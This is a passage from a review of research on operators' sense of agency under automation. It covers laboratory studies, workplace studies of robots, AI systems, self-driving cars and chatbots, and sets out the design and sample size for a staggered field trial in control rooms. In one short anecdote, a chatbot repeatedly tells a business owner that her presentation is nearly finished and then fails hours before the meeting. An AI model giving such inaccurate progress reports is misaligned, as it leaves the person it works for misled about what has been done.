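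*Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* (2023) bears more directly on automation because it varied both the outcome and people's freedom to act. On the implicit measure, people following orders showed a stronger sense of agency after good outcomes than after bad ones. Explicit ratings depended only on whether people were following orders. Outcomes may therefore affect the sense of agency more when a person's own part is small, as it is in automated work, but explicit ratings might not show this.

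Serious consequences also frighten people before anyone knows the outcome. *I just lost it! Fear and anger reduce the sense of agency* reports that inducing either emotion weakened binding. An operator in an emergency may feel less in control for this reason, but fear would probably have the same effect if she were working by hand. It would add to the loss of control caused by automation only if automation made the emergency more frightening.

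### Long delays and quiet hours

In the aircraft experiment, automation clearly affected time estimates only at the two longer delays, but this does not show that the effect would keep growing over delays of minutes. Berberian and colleagues report in their review that the longer the delay before an event, the less willing people are to say they caused it. If delay also weakens the sense of control in manual work, there is less of it for automation to reduce.

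After several minutes, an operator also has to rely on memory and on her knowledge of the process. She may remember clearly who made the decision but have forgotten how it felt to press the key. Her judgement would then depend more on who made the decision, and automation could matter more than it did with a two-second delay. These two arguments conflict, and experiments with delays of a few seconds can't show which is stronger.

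Quiet periods create a different problem, because experimenters measure agency over individual events. Suppose a controller used to resolve thirty conflicts in a shift, and new software leaves her only two. She may feel as much in control of those two as before, or even more if they are the difficult ones. Ratings of each conflict she handles would show no loss, although the software now resolves the other twenty-eight. If researchers asked about the whole shift, she might report a larger loss than any participant in the aircraft experiment, where every trial included a conflict to deal with.

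### A plant operator and an effect twenty minutes later

Software in a chemical plant proposes opening a cooling valve from 40% to 46%. An operator checks the temperature trend and presses "approve". The screen confirms the command half a second later, and the valve moves within a few seconds. The temperature returns to its target twenty minutes later. By then, a colleague has reduced the flow of material into the vessel, which also lowers the temperature.

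The aircraft experiment applies fairly directly to her keypress. Like the participants who only engaged a heading that the machine had chosen and set, she should feel less in control of the adjustment than if she had picked 46% and entered it herself. But if a plant rule requires her to approve every proposal within certain limits, Caspar and colleagues' results suggest that she would not have felt entirely free when entering it herself either, so the difference between the two ways of working would be smaller.

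When an operator uses a computer to move a valve, the confirmation on the screen resembles the computer's voice in Didion and colleagues' game, and the valve's movement resembles the game character's. If their results apply, she may feel some agency over the confirmation and little over the valve.

Her considered judgement is harder to predict because, like a controller who accepts a proposed heading, she falls between the game's two conditions.

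The return to the target temperature has no counterpart in these experiments. It takes twenty minutes, which is 300 times as long as the four-second gap that was the longest at which Buehner and Humphreys found binding. The colleague's action also affects the temperature, so the operator can't tell how much of the drop she caused unless she knows how the process works. If the operator's shift ends after fifteen minutes, someone else will see the outcome.

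Even if she had set the valve by hand, the temperature would still take twenty minutes to respond, and the colleague would still have reduced the flow. Automation should therefore affect her sense of control over the temperature less than her sense of control over the valve setting, even though her job is to control the temperature.

### Whether the differences cancel

Most of the differences suggest that automation reduces operators' sense of control over single events less than it does in the laboratory. Procedures, shared work and slow processes limit how much control operators feel even before automation is introduced, and long practice may help them keep some of it afterwards. The evidence is strongest for the effect of following orders, but it comes from volunteers told to shock each other, and control-room procedures may have a much weaker effect.

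Quiet hours and the replacement of colleagues by automation can reduce people's sense of control, but mainly over a whole shift or the crew's work. The loss they feel over single events is still smaller than in the experiments. An air traffic controller could say that she still feels in control of each conflict she handles but has much less control over her sector than before.

These differences give no strong reason to expect automation to increase felt control where laboratory findings point to a loss. An increase is most likely where a little help improves people's performance, as it did in the joystick experiments. Losses should be largest in workplaces where experienced staff had wide discretion and worked closely with colleagues, but now spend most of the day watching software make the decisions they used to make together.

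## What studies outside the laboratory have found

No published study seems to have measured the sense of agency of pilots, air traffic controllers, surgeons who use robots, or plant, rail or remote operators during their ordinary work, so predictions about how much control they feel they lose remain untested. The closest evidence from a control room comes from the simulator at Halden, where licensed nuclear operators rated their cooperation with the automation and their difficulty with the procedures. People in air traffic control have begun to express doubts about how much control AI will leave them, but these doubts are about the future.

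Outside the laboratory, researchers have studied other kinds of control, such as how freely people organise their work, who is allowed to repair a machine, and how capable people feel when they use a chatbot. Some of the results seem to contradict the experiments, but whether they do depends on what each study measured.

### Robots in experiments and in surveys

Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2025), in *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, searched five databases for empirical work on how robots affect people's autonomy or sense of agency. They selected 22 studies from 728 records. The studies were published between 2011 and early 2024, ten of them in 2023.

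Seven of the 22 studies measured the sense of agency. All seven were experiments, and five of them used binding, mostly with a simple action and a simple outcome such as a tone. One was about delivery robots, two were about social robots, and the other four had no particular setting. Two of the experiments found that people felt less agency when they did a task with a robot than when they did it alone. This agrees with most of the laboratory work on automation, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of people at work.

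In the experiment with delivery robots, people felt more agency when the robot showed the path it was going to take, and less when it showed the path it expected them to take. They felt pressure to follow that path, although nobody had told them to. A heading that software proposes to a controller resembles both displays, because it shows her what the software has worked out and what she is expected to approve.

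Glawe and colleagues excluded studies of people and autonomous systems working as a team, and studies of robots that need a human to control them, such as those used by surgeons or remote operators. Their review therefore can't show that nobody has studied operators. The studies they did include mostly used short laboratory tasks, and Glawe and colleagues call for longer studies in real settings.

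The other fifteen studies measured autonomy. Most took the term from self-determination theory, a theory of motivation in which people are autonomous when they act willingly and in line with their own values. Someone can be autonomous in this sense while doing what a trusted employer asks. Two of the fifteen studies were about industry. In one, Nikolova and colleagues combined survey data with figures on industrial robots and defined autonomy as the freedom to decide how to do one's work. Robots were associated with less autonomy in repetitive work, but with more in work that involved dealing with people or using a computer. Workers with more education lost less autonomy.

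Other surveys also differ on whether employees have more or less autonomy where robots are used. Glawe and colleagues describe a survey of hospitality and tourism staff in China in which those whose jobs involved service robots reported more autonomy. They also cite a Finnish study by Turja and colleagues, which found that workplaces without robots satisfied employees' psychological needs, including autonomy, more often than workplaces with them.

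These comparisons are weak evidence of how robots affect workers, because workplaces that buy robots differ from others in many ways. Even a perfect comparison would not test the laboratory findings, because workers can gain autonomy while feeling less that they caused a particular outcome. A hotel receptionist who sends a robot to deliver towels may have more freedom in how she looks after guests, yet feel she has much less to do with the towels arriving.

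A survey by Kaur and colleagues is harder to dismiss because it asked about help from a machine. The respondents had worked with collaborative robots, which are built to share a task with a person. They reported more autonomy with help that came only when needed than with no help or constant help, although younger respondents reported the most autonomy with no help. The joystick experiments found a similar pattern: a little automation raised people's sense of control and a lot lowered it. The similarity is suggestive, but the survey measured autonomy rather than sense of control, and a preference for moderate help could produce the same pattern without any change in who people felt was causing the result.

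### Machine operators who took over the repairs

Research on job control comes closer to an experiment, because employers sometimes change how much control operators have and researchers can record what happens next. Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990), in *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, studied people who ran computer-controlled assembly machines. Under what they call specialist control, the more common arrangement, operators ran and watched the machines while engineers or other specialists dealt with problems. Under operator control, operators dealt with most problems themselves.

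The researchers studied a change from the first arrangement to the second. After the change, the machines stood idle for less time, especially those whose operation varied most. Operators found the work itself more satisfying and felt less pressure, even though they had more responsibility.

*Operator work design and robotics system performance* (1992), by Wall, Jackson and Davids, provides a second test. It reports that a new payment system led operators on a robotics line to take on more of the fault management. The study covered 101 shifts before the change and 127 after it, and the line gradually ran for more of the time after the change. At first this was because operators responded to faults more quickly, which made each stoppage shorter. Later, they also prevented faults.

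An invented example shows why the two stages matter. A line stops ten times a shift for 12 minutes each time, so it loses 120 minutes. Operators who no longer wait for an engineer cut each stoppage to 8 minutes, and the loss falls to 80. Over the following weeks, they learn to prevent four of the ten stoppages:

6 × 8 = 48 minutes

Operators need only permission to act to make repairs quicker, but to reduce the number of faults they need knowledge that they pick up by acting. Neither result depends on whether they feel more in control. The payment system may also have given them a reason to work harder, though it is not obvious why a purely financial effect would have produced quicker repairs first and fewer faults later.

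These results are the best evidence from real workplaces that giving operators more control can improve performance. They do not clearly support the conjecture by Berberian and colleagues that a stronger sense of agency would keep operators in the loop. The workplace researchers changed who dealt with the machine's problems and did not vary the machine's share of the work, which was the only thing meant to change in the aircraft experiment. The operators may well have felt more agency over restarting a stopped line, since they now did it themselves, but the researchers reported only downtime, satisfaction and pressure.

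This research also used "control" in a particular sense. In *Advanced manufacturing technology and work design*, Wall, Corbett and colleagues treat it as one of four features of an operator's job that new technology can alter, along with the mental demands of the work, responsibility for production, and contact with other people. An operator who starts repairing her own machine probably sees all four change, so it would be hard to attribute her greater satisfaction to control alone.

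At another site, giving operators of complex technology more responsibility did not produce the expected rise in performance. Investigators suspected that the operators had too little feedback about the faults they could correct. A controller who can overrule software but never learns whether she was right to do so may have the same problem.

Evidence from whole companies suggests that automation and job control can rise together. *Integrated manufacturing, empowerment, and company performance* covers 80 manufacturers. Those that made more use of integrated manufacturing, a combination of advanced technology, just-in-time stock control and quality management, also tended to give shop-floor workers richer jobs and more skills. Companies with more of this empowerment later performed better, even after allowing for earlier performance. Integrated manufacturing had little relation to later performance,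 with a minor exception for the advanced technology. Because the measure of integrated manufacturing included two management practices, the study can't show the effect of automation alone, but it does count against assuming that a more automated factory must give its workers less say.

*The Human Side of Robotics* is a field study of a robot's introduction in a factory. Workers reported less fatigue but more downtime, and the robot changed both the operators' jobs and their dealings with other workers. Over time, the workers' beliefs about robots became more complicated and more pessimistic. This growing pessimism is a reason to doubt that months of practice with one system would soften a loss of felt control, though workers could think worse of robots in general while feeling more at home with their own.

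An air traffic control centre that introduces software to send headings must also decide who adjusts the software's settings and who investigates its mistakes. If controllers do both, their job control might rise even though they feel less in control of each aircraft. If engineers do both, controllers could lose job control as well as the feeling of control over each aircraft. The laboratory experiments might correctly predict that controllers will feel less in control of each aircraft in both cases, but still miss most of the difference between the controllers' jobs in the two cases.

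### AI that advises, decides or directs

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people in the United States who had used an AI system at work for at least three months. In interviews of about an hour and a half, participants showed how the system worked, usually by demonstrating what they typed in, what came out and what they did next. The researchers distinguished three roles that the systems played.

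| Role of the AI | Workers interviewed | Who decides | Who answers for the decision | What workers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Six physicians | The physician | The physician | Warnings about when the advice may be unreliable |
| Arbiter | Five bankers and loan officers | The system | The bank worker, to the customer | Reasons to pass on, and a way to record exceptions |
| Manager | Two crew members at a chain, three office professionals | The system, by default | The worker, especially if she departs from it | A view of how the system allocates work, and a way to challenge it |

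At the bank, an automated system approved or refused loans, and workers told the customers. One worker said, "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it." Like the people in Didion and colleagues' game who could only press the space bar, she started a process, did not choose its result, and did not regard the decision as her own. Her remark is a judgement of agency, and its direction is what we would expect from the experiments. But it is also a correct description of how the bank makes loans, so we can't tell from it how much control she felt while doing her job.

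One worker's complaint was about responsibility, which the experiments on automation mostly leave out. Some of her colleagues described customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical bills or a natural disaster. These colleagues thought the system had not accounted for the circumstances, but they had few ways to add them. Having to defend the decision might bother a worker in this position more than not having made it.

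The third role is the most relevant to supervisors who formally have the last word. A recruiting director told the researchers that he could reject the system's recommendation, but that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Software that lets a controller accept or reject a heading is an assistant if her centre treats rejection as a normal part of her job, but it is closer to a manager if she has to write a report each time she rejects one. The level of automation is the same in both cases, yet she would probably feel freer in the first. Two workplaces with identical equipment could therefore differ in this way, and experiments that vary only how much of the task is automated would not detect it.

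Workers in the third group also found ways to take back control. One crew member said that staff followed the scheduling system while somebody was checking, and then "we just go back to what we want". Participants in an experiment can't change their assigned condition, but workers partly shape the automation they live with through such adjustments. This should reduce the loss of control where workers can ignore the system, which is much harder in a plant where software opens the valves.

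The same crew member missed the contact with managers and colleagues that the system had replaced. This is consistent with the idea that people can lose something when automation replaces a colleague, though he may have missed the company rather than any shared sense of control.

The comparison between the AI's roles has a serious weakness, because each role appeared in only one occupation. Everyone whose AI was an assistant was a physician, and physicians' training and legal position give them authority whatever software they use. Nobody in the study moved from one role to another. Lee and colleagues can therefore describe what people in each position wanted, but they can't separate the effect of the AI's role from the effect of being a doctor, a banker or a member of a shift crew.

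### Drivers who bought the automation themselves

Although it isn't their job, owners of partly self-driving cars are supervisors in a fairly strict sense, because they monitor the system, choose its settings and take over when it fails. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 of these owners for 45 to 90 minutes each. All had owned their car for at least six months, 13 were men, and 12 drove a Tesla.

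One driver said he felt free to sing and eat on a quiet motorway, as long as he kept hold of the wheel. At other times he was "a 100th of a second away from grabbing it all the time", and found driving exhausting. The car was doing much the same share of the driving in both situations, but he could count on it only in the first. When he couldn't count on it, he had to work harder without having any more say in what it did.

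The driver's account is relevant to the conflict between the dots and balloon tasks, in which unreliable systems went with stronger binding but lower ratings of agency. It fits both results if binding reflects effort and ratings reflect control. A single recollection can't confirm that, but it is an everyday case in which more effort went with less control.

Drivers gave mixed accounts of handovers. One said that the car had never handed back control without an understandable reason. Another complained that the system disengaged whenever things got slightly confusing, and had read about this happening just before accidents. Handovers could also happen by mistake. The car needed light, constant pressure on the wheel to detect the driver, but a flinch or a tap on the brake switched the system off. "Oh, I didn't want it," said the driver who had found himself steering again. He had gained full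 control without wanting or meaning to, which is not explained by an account of automation as a dial that gives control to one side or the other.

Most drivers also adjusted what the system did, by changing how aggressively it drove, switching off warnings that didn't suit local roads, or avoiding using it in crowds. Some learned the system's limits through trial and error, since the car didn't explain its behaviour. Sudden braking for no visible reason particularly troubled them because they couldn't predict it. This is consistent with the experiments in which people felt more agency when a system announced what it would do next.

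Perry and Ammari asked about agency but did not measure the sense of agency, and their data can't show whether these drivers felt less in control than they would have in an ordinary car. Perry and Ammari acknowledge that people may misremember events. Interviews about unexpected behaviour also elicit accounts of journeys on which something went wrong and leave out the many uneventful ones.

### Chatbot users who feel more capable

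The result that seems to conflict most with the laboratory findings comes from *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025. The main participants all used at least one chatbot daily. Each recorded short videos about three noteworthy experiences with AI, good or bad, and then talked to the researchers for about two hours at home or at work. In each country, the researchers also interviewed four of them together with a friend or relative, so they could check the participant's account against someone else's. Twelve took part in a further interview.

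They most often reported a gain in agency. Beacock and colleagues sort these gains into five kinds: getting tasks done, thinking clearly, managing emotions, dealing with other people and, less commonly, navigating institutions. One man identified a part he needed to mend a door. A woman in Singapore used a chatbot to prepare emails and meetings, and credited it with winning her more respect from colleagues and better pay.

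The researchers define agency as the ability to take meaningful action that shapes the world. They say that people's sense of agency can't be reduced to the direct feeling of control over actions and their consequences that the experiments measure. The woman in Singapore could feel less agency over an email because the chatbot had written most of it, and also feel that she was becoming more effective at her job.

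The feeling of control over a single action may be connected to the feeling of capacity that builds up over months. People in the joystick experiments felt more control when a little help improved their results, so the success of an email could make its sender feel that she contributed more to it. But the longer-term feeling also depends on things that no single trial contains, such as a promotion or the end of a bad relationship.

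Some of the participants' doubts are closer to the concerns of human factors research. One man was pleased that AI had improved his data analysis, but caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself, "You're getting dumb." Others feared becoming dependent. Many felt more capable in their own lives but still powerless over AI's effects on society. Beacock and colleagues warn that a perceived gain may not bring lasting ability.

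One takeover in their material shows how much chatbot use differs from supervisory work. A business owner had asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her that the work was nearly finished. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she made the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because she thought its benefits outweighed such failures. A controller whose software fails may have only seconds to take over, and can't accept one bad error because the software is generally useful.

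The gains also varied with people's circumstances, and were largest among those whose lives were unstable and who had few people to rely on. A young man who had long felt in charge of his life, and who used AI only to look things up, reported no gain. Experienced operators have training, colleagues and procedures to rely on at work, so they may have more in common with him than with the participants who gained most. This extrapolates from a few individuals, but it is another reason not to expect a similar rise in a control room.

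### What willing users can tell us about operators

Daily users are people who tried a chatbot and kept using it. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Out of 100 people who try one, 40 come to feel more capable and 60 less. All of the 40 continue, while three quarters of the 60 give up, leaving 15. A researcher who then recruits daily users will find that

40 / (40 + 15) = 73%

report a gain, although most of those who tried it had a loss. The real proportions are unknown, and Beacock and colleagues chose heavy users deliberately, because they wanted to study the effects of long use. They don't claim that the sample represents the population.

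The drivers had selected themselves too, by paying for the car. Both groups could stop using the system for an afternoon or switch to something else, as one salesman did when his usual chatbot got stuck. A controller whose employer installs new software normally can't do either. If the 60 people in the example were controllers, they would still be using the system.

Selection can also bias findings against automation. Lee and colleagues recruited workers through university mailing lists and workplace flyers, and employees with a grievance about a system may be especially willing to discuss it. The crew members who resented their scheduling software might be typical of their workplace or its most dissatisfied employees.

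Google, which has an interest in the finding that AI makes people feel more capable, funded the chatbot study and employed four of its nine researchers. However, most participants mainly used a competitor's product, and the researchers reported participants' fears, failures and lack of gains in some detail. The funding is therefore more a reason to want the study repeated independently than to dismiss the interviews.

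All the interview studies depend on what people say about themselves, which is good evidence that someone feels more capable but much weaker evidence of why. One participant credited a chatbot with reversing her prediabetes and getting an abusive manager fired, but she had also changed her diet or taken other steps herself, and the interviews can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of her own actions. Beacock and colleagues accept that their method doesn't allow firm causal conclusions. After months of use, people also have a story about themselves, which the researchers' questions about change over time may have encouraged.

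None of these studies looked at whether people feel just as much in control of a particular outcome when a machine decides and acts as when they do so themselves, so none could directly contradict the experiments. The banker's remark about loans, though limited, agrees with the experiments. The factory research altered a different kind of control, and the chatbot users were describing their lives rather than a particular outcome. The factory results may still be the most useful to an employer, because they concern something she can change without replacing the machine.

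## What a field study would have to show

In a useful field study, the researchers would state beforehand which results would count as evidence that the laboratory findings don't hold in the workplace. They would also test what happens when the machine takes over the action itself, the change on which results from different laboratory tasks agree best. In air traffic control, they could study an upgrade after which the software, instead of proposing a heading and waiting for the controller to click, sends the heading unless she stops it.

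### Claims that a study could refute

The laboratory findings transfer in direction if controllers feel less in control of how conflicts end after the upgrade than before it. This claim fails if their ratings of control rise, or if the study is precise enough to rule out any loss that would matter.

Transfer in size means that controllers lose about as much of their sense of control at work as they do in a laboratory task that automates the same step. A study needs to define "about as much" as a range, for example from two thirds of the laboratory loss to one and a half times that loss. With that range, if the controllers' ratings fall by 1.2 in the laboratory, they must fall by between 0.8 and 1.8 at work to support the claim.

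Transfer in consequences means that controllers who lose more of their sense of control also take longer to correct the software's mistakes. The claim is wrong if their ratings of control fall substantially but they correct mistakes as fast as before. Researchers need records of what controllers did, not just their own accounts, because a controller who feels like a bystander may say she reacted slowly when she didn't.

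### Staggering the upgrade

Suppose a company has sixteen comparable control rooms with ten controllers each. It upgrades four rooms every two months and draws lots to decide the order.

| Rooms | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 | Months 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Old | New | New | New | New |
| 5–8 | Old | Old | New | New | New |
| 9–12 | Old | Old | Old | New | New |
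| 13–16 | Old | Old | Old | Old | New |

Medical researchers call this a stepped wedge trial. *Sample size requirements and intra-cluster correlations for stepped wedge cluster randomised trials* (Hughes-Gooding, Baggio and colleagues, 2026) recommends the design for changes that are hard to reverse or that an organisation will make whatever the trial finds. Control-room software fits both descriptions.

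A field study would have to compare the change in ratings in upgraded rooms with the change in rooms still waiting for the upgrade, because ratings can drift for other reasons. In *Mobile App–Based Tracking of Daily Explicit and Implicit Sense of Agency*, 100 adults in Japan answered a questionnaire on a phone app for three months. Their general sense of agency declined slightly, although the researchers only observed them. If ratings fall from 7.0 to 6.2 in upgraded rooms and from 7.0 to 6.7 in waiting rooms, the upgrade accounts for only 0.5 of the 0.8-point fall.

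*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* distinguishes "vertical" comparisons, between rooms in the same period, from "horizontal" ones, between periods in the same room. Vertical comparisons preserve the benefit of drawing lots for the order in which rooms change. If the company chose the order, it might start with its best-staffed or keenest rooms, whose controllers might have reacted differently to any change.

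Random dates can't separate the effect of the automation from the effects of other changes made on the same day. Upgrades often bring new displays, training and staff cuts, any of which could alter how much control people feel. The company should therefore install the new displays and train everyone before the first month, then change only whether the software waits for a click. It should also keep staffing the same until the study ends. According to *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*, participating sites ideally don't know when they will switch, though in practice they may want time to prepare. Controllers need notice, so their ratings might change before the upgrade. Researchers can check for this by looking at ratings from the last weeks under the old system.

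### Questions during the shift

The software could randomly select a few resolved conflicts per shift and, once traffic is quiet, prompt the controller to rate how much she felt she had caused each outcome.

The software should choose which conflicts to ask the operator about from all that occur, including those in which she did nothing. It should also record when she was too busy to answer, since she may feel least in control at those times. A separate question at the end of the shift would cover the hours when nothing happened.

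*The development of a sense of control scale* notes that researchers have used very different measures of the experience of control without examining how participants prefer to report it. A pilot study could let controllers try several wordings and explain what they took each to mean. The chosen wording should then stay the same throughout the field study and in the laboratory task. Glawe and colleagues also ask for standard instruments in research on robots, where differences between studies are otherwise hard to interpret.

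### Records of what people did

A customer service experiment provides a model for the behavioural part. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI system that handled standard customer chats, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The researchers also had data from the previous 14 days, so they could compare how each group changed. Alibaba paid workers by volume for standard chats, whether the AI or a person handled them, so supervisors did not earn less per chat by leaving it to the AI.

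Activity logs recorded when workers clicked, typed or looked up a customer's history. The researchers could also tell whether a worker chose to take over a chat or was assigned it by an algorithm. This distinction matters for the sense of control because a controller who steps in on her own initiative has been following events, while one who responds to an alarm may not have been.

When the algorithm handed over a chat because the customer was upset, workers sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than when it handed over a technical problem. Perhaps they felt less responsible for a conversation the AI had spoiled. They may also have thought they couldn't win the customer back, or disliked dealing with angry people. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations using logs alone, but asking workers after each takeover how much control they felt might help.

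The supervisors also paid more attention to the chats that the AI couldn't handle. A study of control rooms should therefore also record tasks the upgrade doesn't cover. Otherwise, researchers might see controllers checking headings less often and conclude that they had disengaged, when they were concentrating on harder problems.

In a control room, the logs would record how often controllers overruled the software and how long they took. Researchers would have to define these times so that they mean the same before and after the upgrade. They could, for example, measure the time from when an unsuitable heading appears until the controller corrects it, by rejecting it under the old system or countermanding it under the new one. Countermanding inherently takes longer than rejecting, so researchers would need to compare controllers who use the same system but whose sense of control has fallen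 by different amounts.

Even then, a link between felt control and reaction time would not show that losing felt control slowed anyone down. A controller who is losing interest in the job might both feel less in control and react later. Measurements from before the upgrade would reduce this problem but not remove it, so the study could more easily refute the claim about consequences than establish it.

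### The same people in the laboratory

Before the first upgrade, every controller would also do a short task like the one in the aircraft experiment, with one condition in which she approves the machine's heading and another in which the machine sends it. If controllers lose their sense of control in the task but not at work, something about the work preserves it. If they lose it in neither, their results probably differ from those of earlier experiments because of who they are, for instance because of their years of experience. Without the laboratory task, researchers could not distinguish these cases.

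Researchers could also check whether the controllers who lose most in the laboratory lose most at work. They should compare controllers within the same room, who had the same traffic and the same upgrade date. Random error in both measures would weaken the correlation. Suppose that the true correlation is .5, and that repeating each measurement on the same people would give correlations of .7 in the laboratory and .6 at work. The researchers should then expect to observe

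0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.6) = 0.32

With 160 controllers, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from roughly .17 to .46, enough to establish a link but not to predict how any one controller will react. A weak correlation would not show that the size of the effect fails to transfer, because the average losses in the laboratory and the workplace might match even if individual controllers' losses did not.

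### How many control rooms

The simplest study would upgrade half the rooms and compare the two groups once. If all ratings were independent, 128 operators, 64 in each group, would give an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.5, which here means half the standard deviation of operators' average ratings.

Operators in the same room share supervisors, traffic and gossip, so their ratings are probably not independent. The within-room correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation that lies between rooms. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction, called the design effect, for m people per room. With ten operators in each room and a correlation of 0.1, it is

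1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9

The study then needs 128 × 1.9 = 243 operators, or 25 rooms, and 26 if the groups are to be equal. Using larger rooms doesn't reduce the number of rooms much. With 20 operators per room, the design effect is 2.9 and the study needs 371 operators in 19 rooms. However large the rooms are, the study needs at least 13 of them (128 × 0.1 = 12.8).

The number of rooms needed also depends heavily on ρ, which nobody seems to have estimated for felt control in control rooms. With ten operators per room, a ρ of 0.05 would lower the number to 19, and a ρ of 0.2 would raise it to 36. Rutterford and colleagues describe two ways to handle such uncertainty, making a cautious guess or estimating ρ from the study's own early data.

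A staggered study can need fewer rooms because each room is measured under both systems. Baio, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Sample size calculation for a stepped wedge trial*, review a correction factor for this design. With J steps, K operators per room, one round of ratings before the first step and one after each step, it is

[1 + ρ(JK + K − 1)] / [1 + ρ(JK/2 + K − 1)] × 3(1 − ρ) / [2(J − 1/J)]

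For four steps, ten operators and a correlation of 0.1, this gives

(5.9 / 3.9) × (2.7 / 7.5) = 0.545

and 128 × 0.545 = 70 operators in each period, or seven rooms. Hemming (2016), in *Sample size calculations for stepped wedge trials using design effects*, shows that such factors are exact only if the same number of rooms switches at each step, which makes it eight rooms, two per step.

Much of the reduction in required rooms, from 25 to eight, depends on convenient assumptions. The following table shows the effect of relaxing them one at a time, using the same kind of statistical model.

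| What the calculation allows for | Rooms for 80% power |
|---|---|
| The same immediate effect in every room | 8 |
| Also, ratings in different periods are only 80% as alike as ratings in the same period | 8, with no margin |
| Also, the effect may grow or fade after the upgrade | 16 |
| Also, the effect varies between rooms (standard deviation 0.3) | About 28 |

If the effect varied that much between rooms, the simple comparison would need about 30 rooms, and staggering the upgrade would barely reduce that number. The main advantages of staggering would then be that every room gets the upgrade and that researchers can follow what happens over several months.

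Following the same operators throughout should reduce the number of rooms needed, because these formulas treat each round of ratings as coming from new people. Baio and colleagues say that the formulas probably overestimate the sample needed when researchers measure the same people repeatedly. If half the variation between operators within a room is stable over time, the number of rooms in the third row falls from 16 to 12. Staff turnover would offset some of that reduction. *Sample size and power calculations for open cohort longitudinal cluster randomized trials* (Kasza, Hooper and colleagues, 2020) covers studies in which people take part in only some periods.

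The formulas also become unreliable when there are very few rooms. Barker, D'Este and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum number of clusters and comparison of analysis methods*, simulated thousands of staggered trials with yes-or-no outcomes. With only three groups, none of the common analyses both avoided bias and kept false positives at 5%. They recommend that at least two groups switch at each step of a three-step trial. The warning probably also applies to ratings, although these are not yes-or-no outcomes.

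Even 16 comparable rooms may be hard to find. The example trial in Hughes-Gooding and colleagues uses 50 of the 132 public intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand that report to a shared database. But a national air traffic service usually has only a few large centres, and chemical plants seldom run identical equipment. Researchers could give teams within one centre the new software on different dates, but the teams would talk to each other and might have to hand over traffic between the two versions.

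### If the effect changes with practice

One of the main questions about transfer is whether operators get used to automation, and the standard analysis of a staggered study can give a badly wrong answer. That analysis assumes that the full effect appears at once and then stays the same. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2021) shows that when this is false, the estimate is a weighted sum of the effects in each period after the switch, and some of the weights can be negative. Weights can be negative because rooms that switched early also serve as a comparison for rooms that switch later. If the early rooms are still changing, their change can be mistaken for a general trend.

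The next table applies their formula to four steps, ten operators per room and a correlation of 0.1. It uses two invented sets of effects with the same average.

| Period since the upgrade | Weight | Loss that grows | Loss that fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.91 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Second | 0.30 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Third | −0.05 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Fourth | −0.15 | −0.7 | 0 |
| True average | | −0.33 | −0.33 |
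| Standard estimate | | +0.10 | −0.84 |

If controllers gradually lose touch with the traffic, the standard analysis will show them feeling slightly more in control. If they are unsettled at first and then adapt, it will show a greater loss of control than they felt in any period. These errors could mislead both those who think the laboratory findings transfer to the workplace and those who doubt it.

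*A Framework for Parametric Time-Varying Treatment Effects* (2026) reports that leaving out the weeks just after each upgrade reduces the bias but does not remove it when an effect takes hold slowly. It is better to estimate a separate effect for each period since the upgrade and then average them, as Kenny and colleagues propose. This raises the number of rooms required from 8 to 16. The larger study is worthwhile for the question of practice because the separate effects show whether felt control recovers.

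### Cheaper designs

Researchers could randomly choose which of the two modes a single control room uses in each two-hour block. They would then compare each controller's results in the two modes under similar traffic, and about 33 controllers might be enough to detect a standardised effect of 0.5. Medical researchers do something similar when whole hospitals alternate between treatments. *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design* explains that sample-size calculations must allow for both the grouping of people and the switching between treatments.

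This design would quickly test the direction of the effect, but like the aircraft experiment, it would switch people between conditions too often for anyone to get months of practice with one system. Frequent switching could also leave someone unsure which mode is running, which is dangerous if she thinks the software still needs her click before it acts.

A natural experiment avoids interfering with the work. Many companies introduce software in stages for their own reasons, and researchers could collect ratings during the rollout. They would have to show that, before the upgrade, ratings followed parallel trends in the rooms that got the software early and those that got it late. Even then, managers may have chosen the early rooms because they expected the change to go well there. Once a company has decided to proceed in stages, persuading it to set the order by lot takes little effort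 and makes the result much more convincing.

Full-scope simulators are a good step between the laboratory and the workplace. Researchers can test qualified operators, change one feature of the automation, and make it fail at the same moment for everyone. If operators felt less in control in the simulator, that would show that expertise alone doesn't prevent the loss. If they felt no less in control, the result would be harder to interpret, because they know that nobody can be hurt and that an experiment usually contains a failure. That result also wouldn't show what happens after months of routine work.

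### What different results would mean

Researchers can treat a non-significant result as evidence of no important loss only if they decided beforehand how large a loss would be important. Suppose they choose 0.5 standard deviations, because the employer would not redesign the system for a smaller loss. A study with 80% power to detect that loss has a 95% confidence interval extending about 0.35 standard deviations either side of its estimate. If the upgrade makes no difference, 80% of such studies will rule out a loss of 0.5. Ruling out a loss of 0.25 as often would take about four times as many rooms.

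In the table below, the same controllers lose 1.2 standard deviations in the laboratory task unless it says otherwise, and negative losses are gains.

| Loss of felt control at work (95% interval) | Other findings | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (0.85 to 1.55) | Controllers who lost more corrected mistakes later | Transfer in direction and size, and possibly in consequences |
| 1.2 (0.85 to 1.55) | No meaningful delay in corrections | Transfer in direction and size, but not in consequences |
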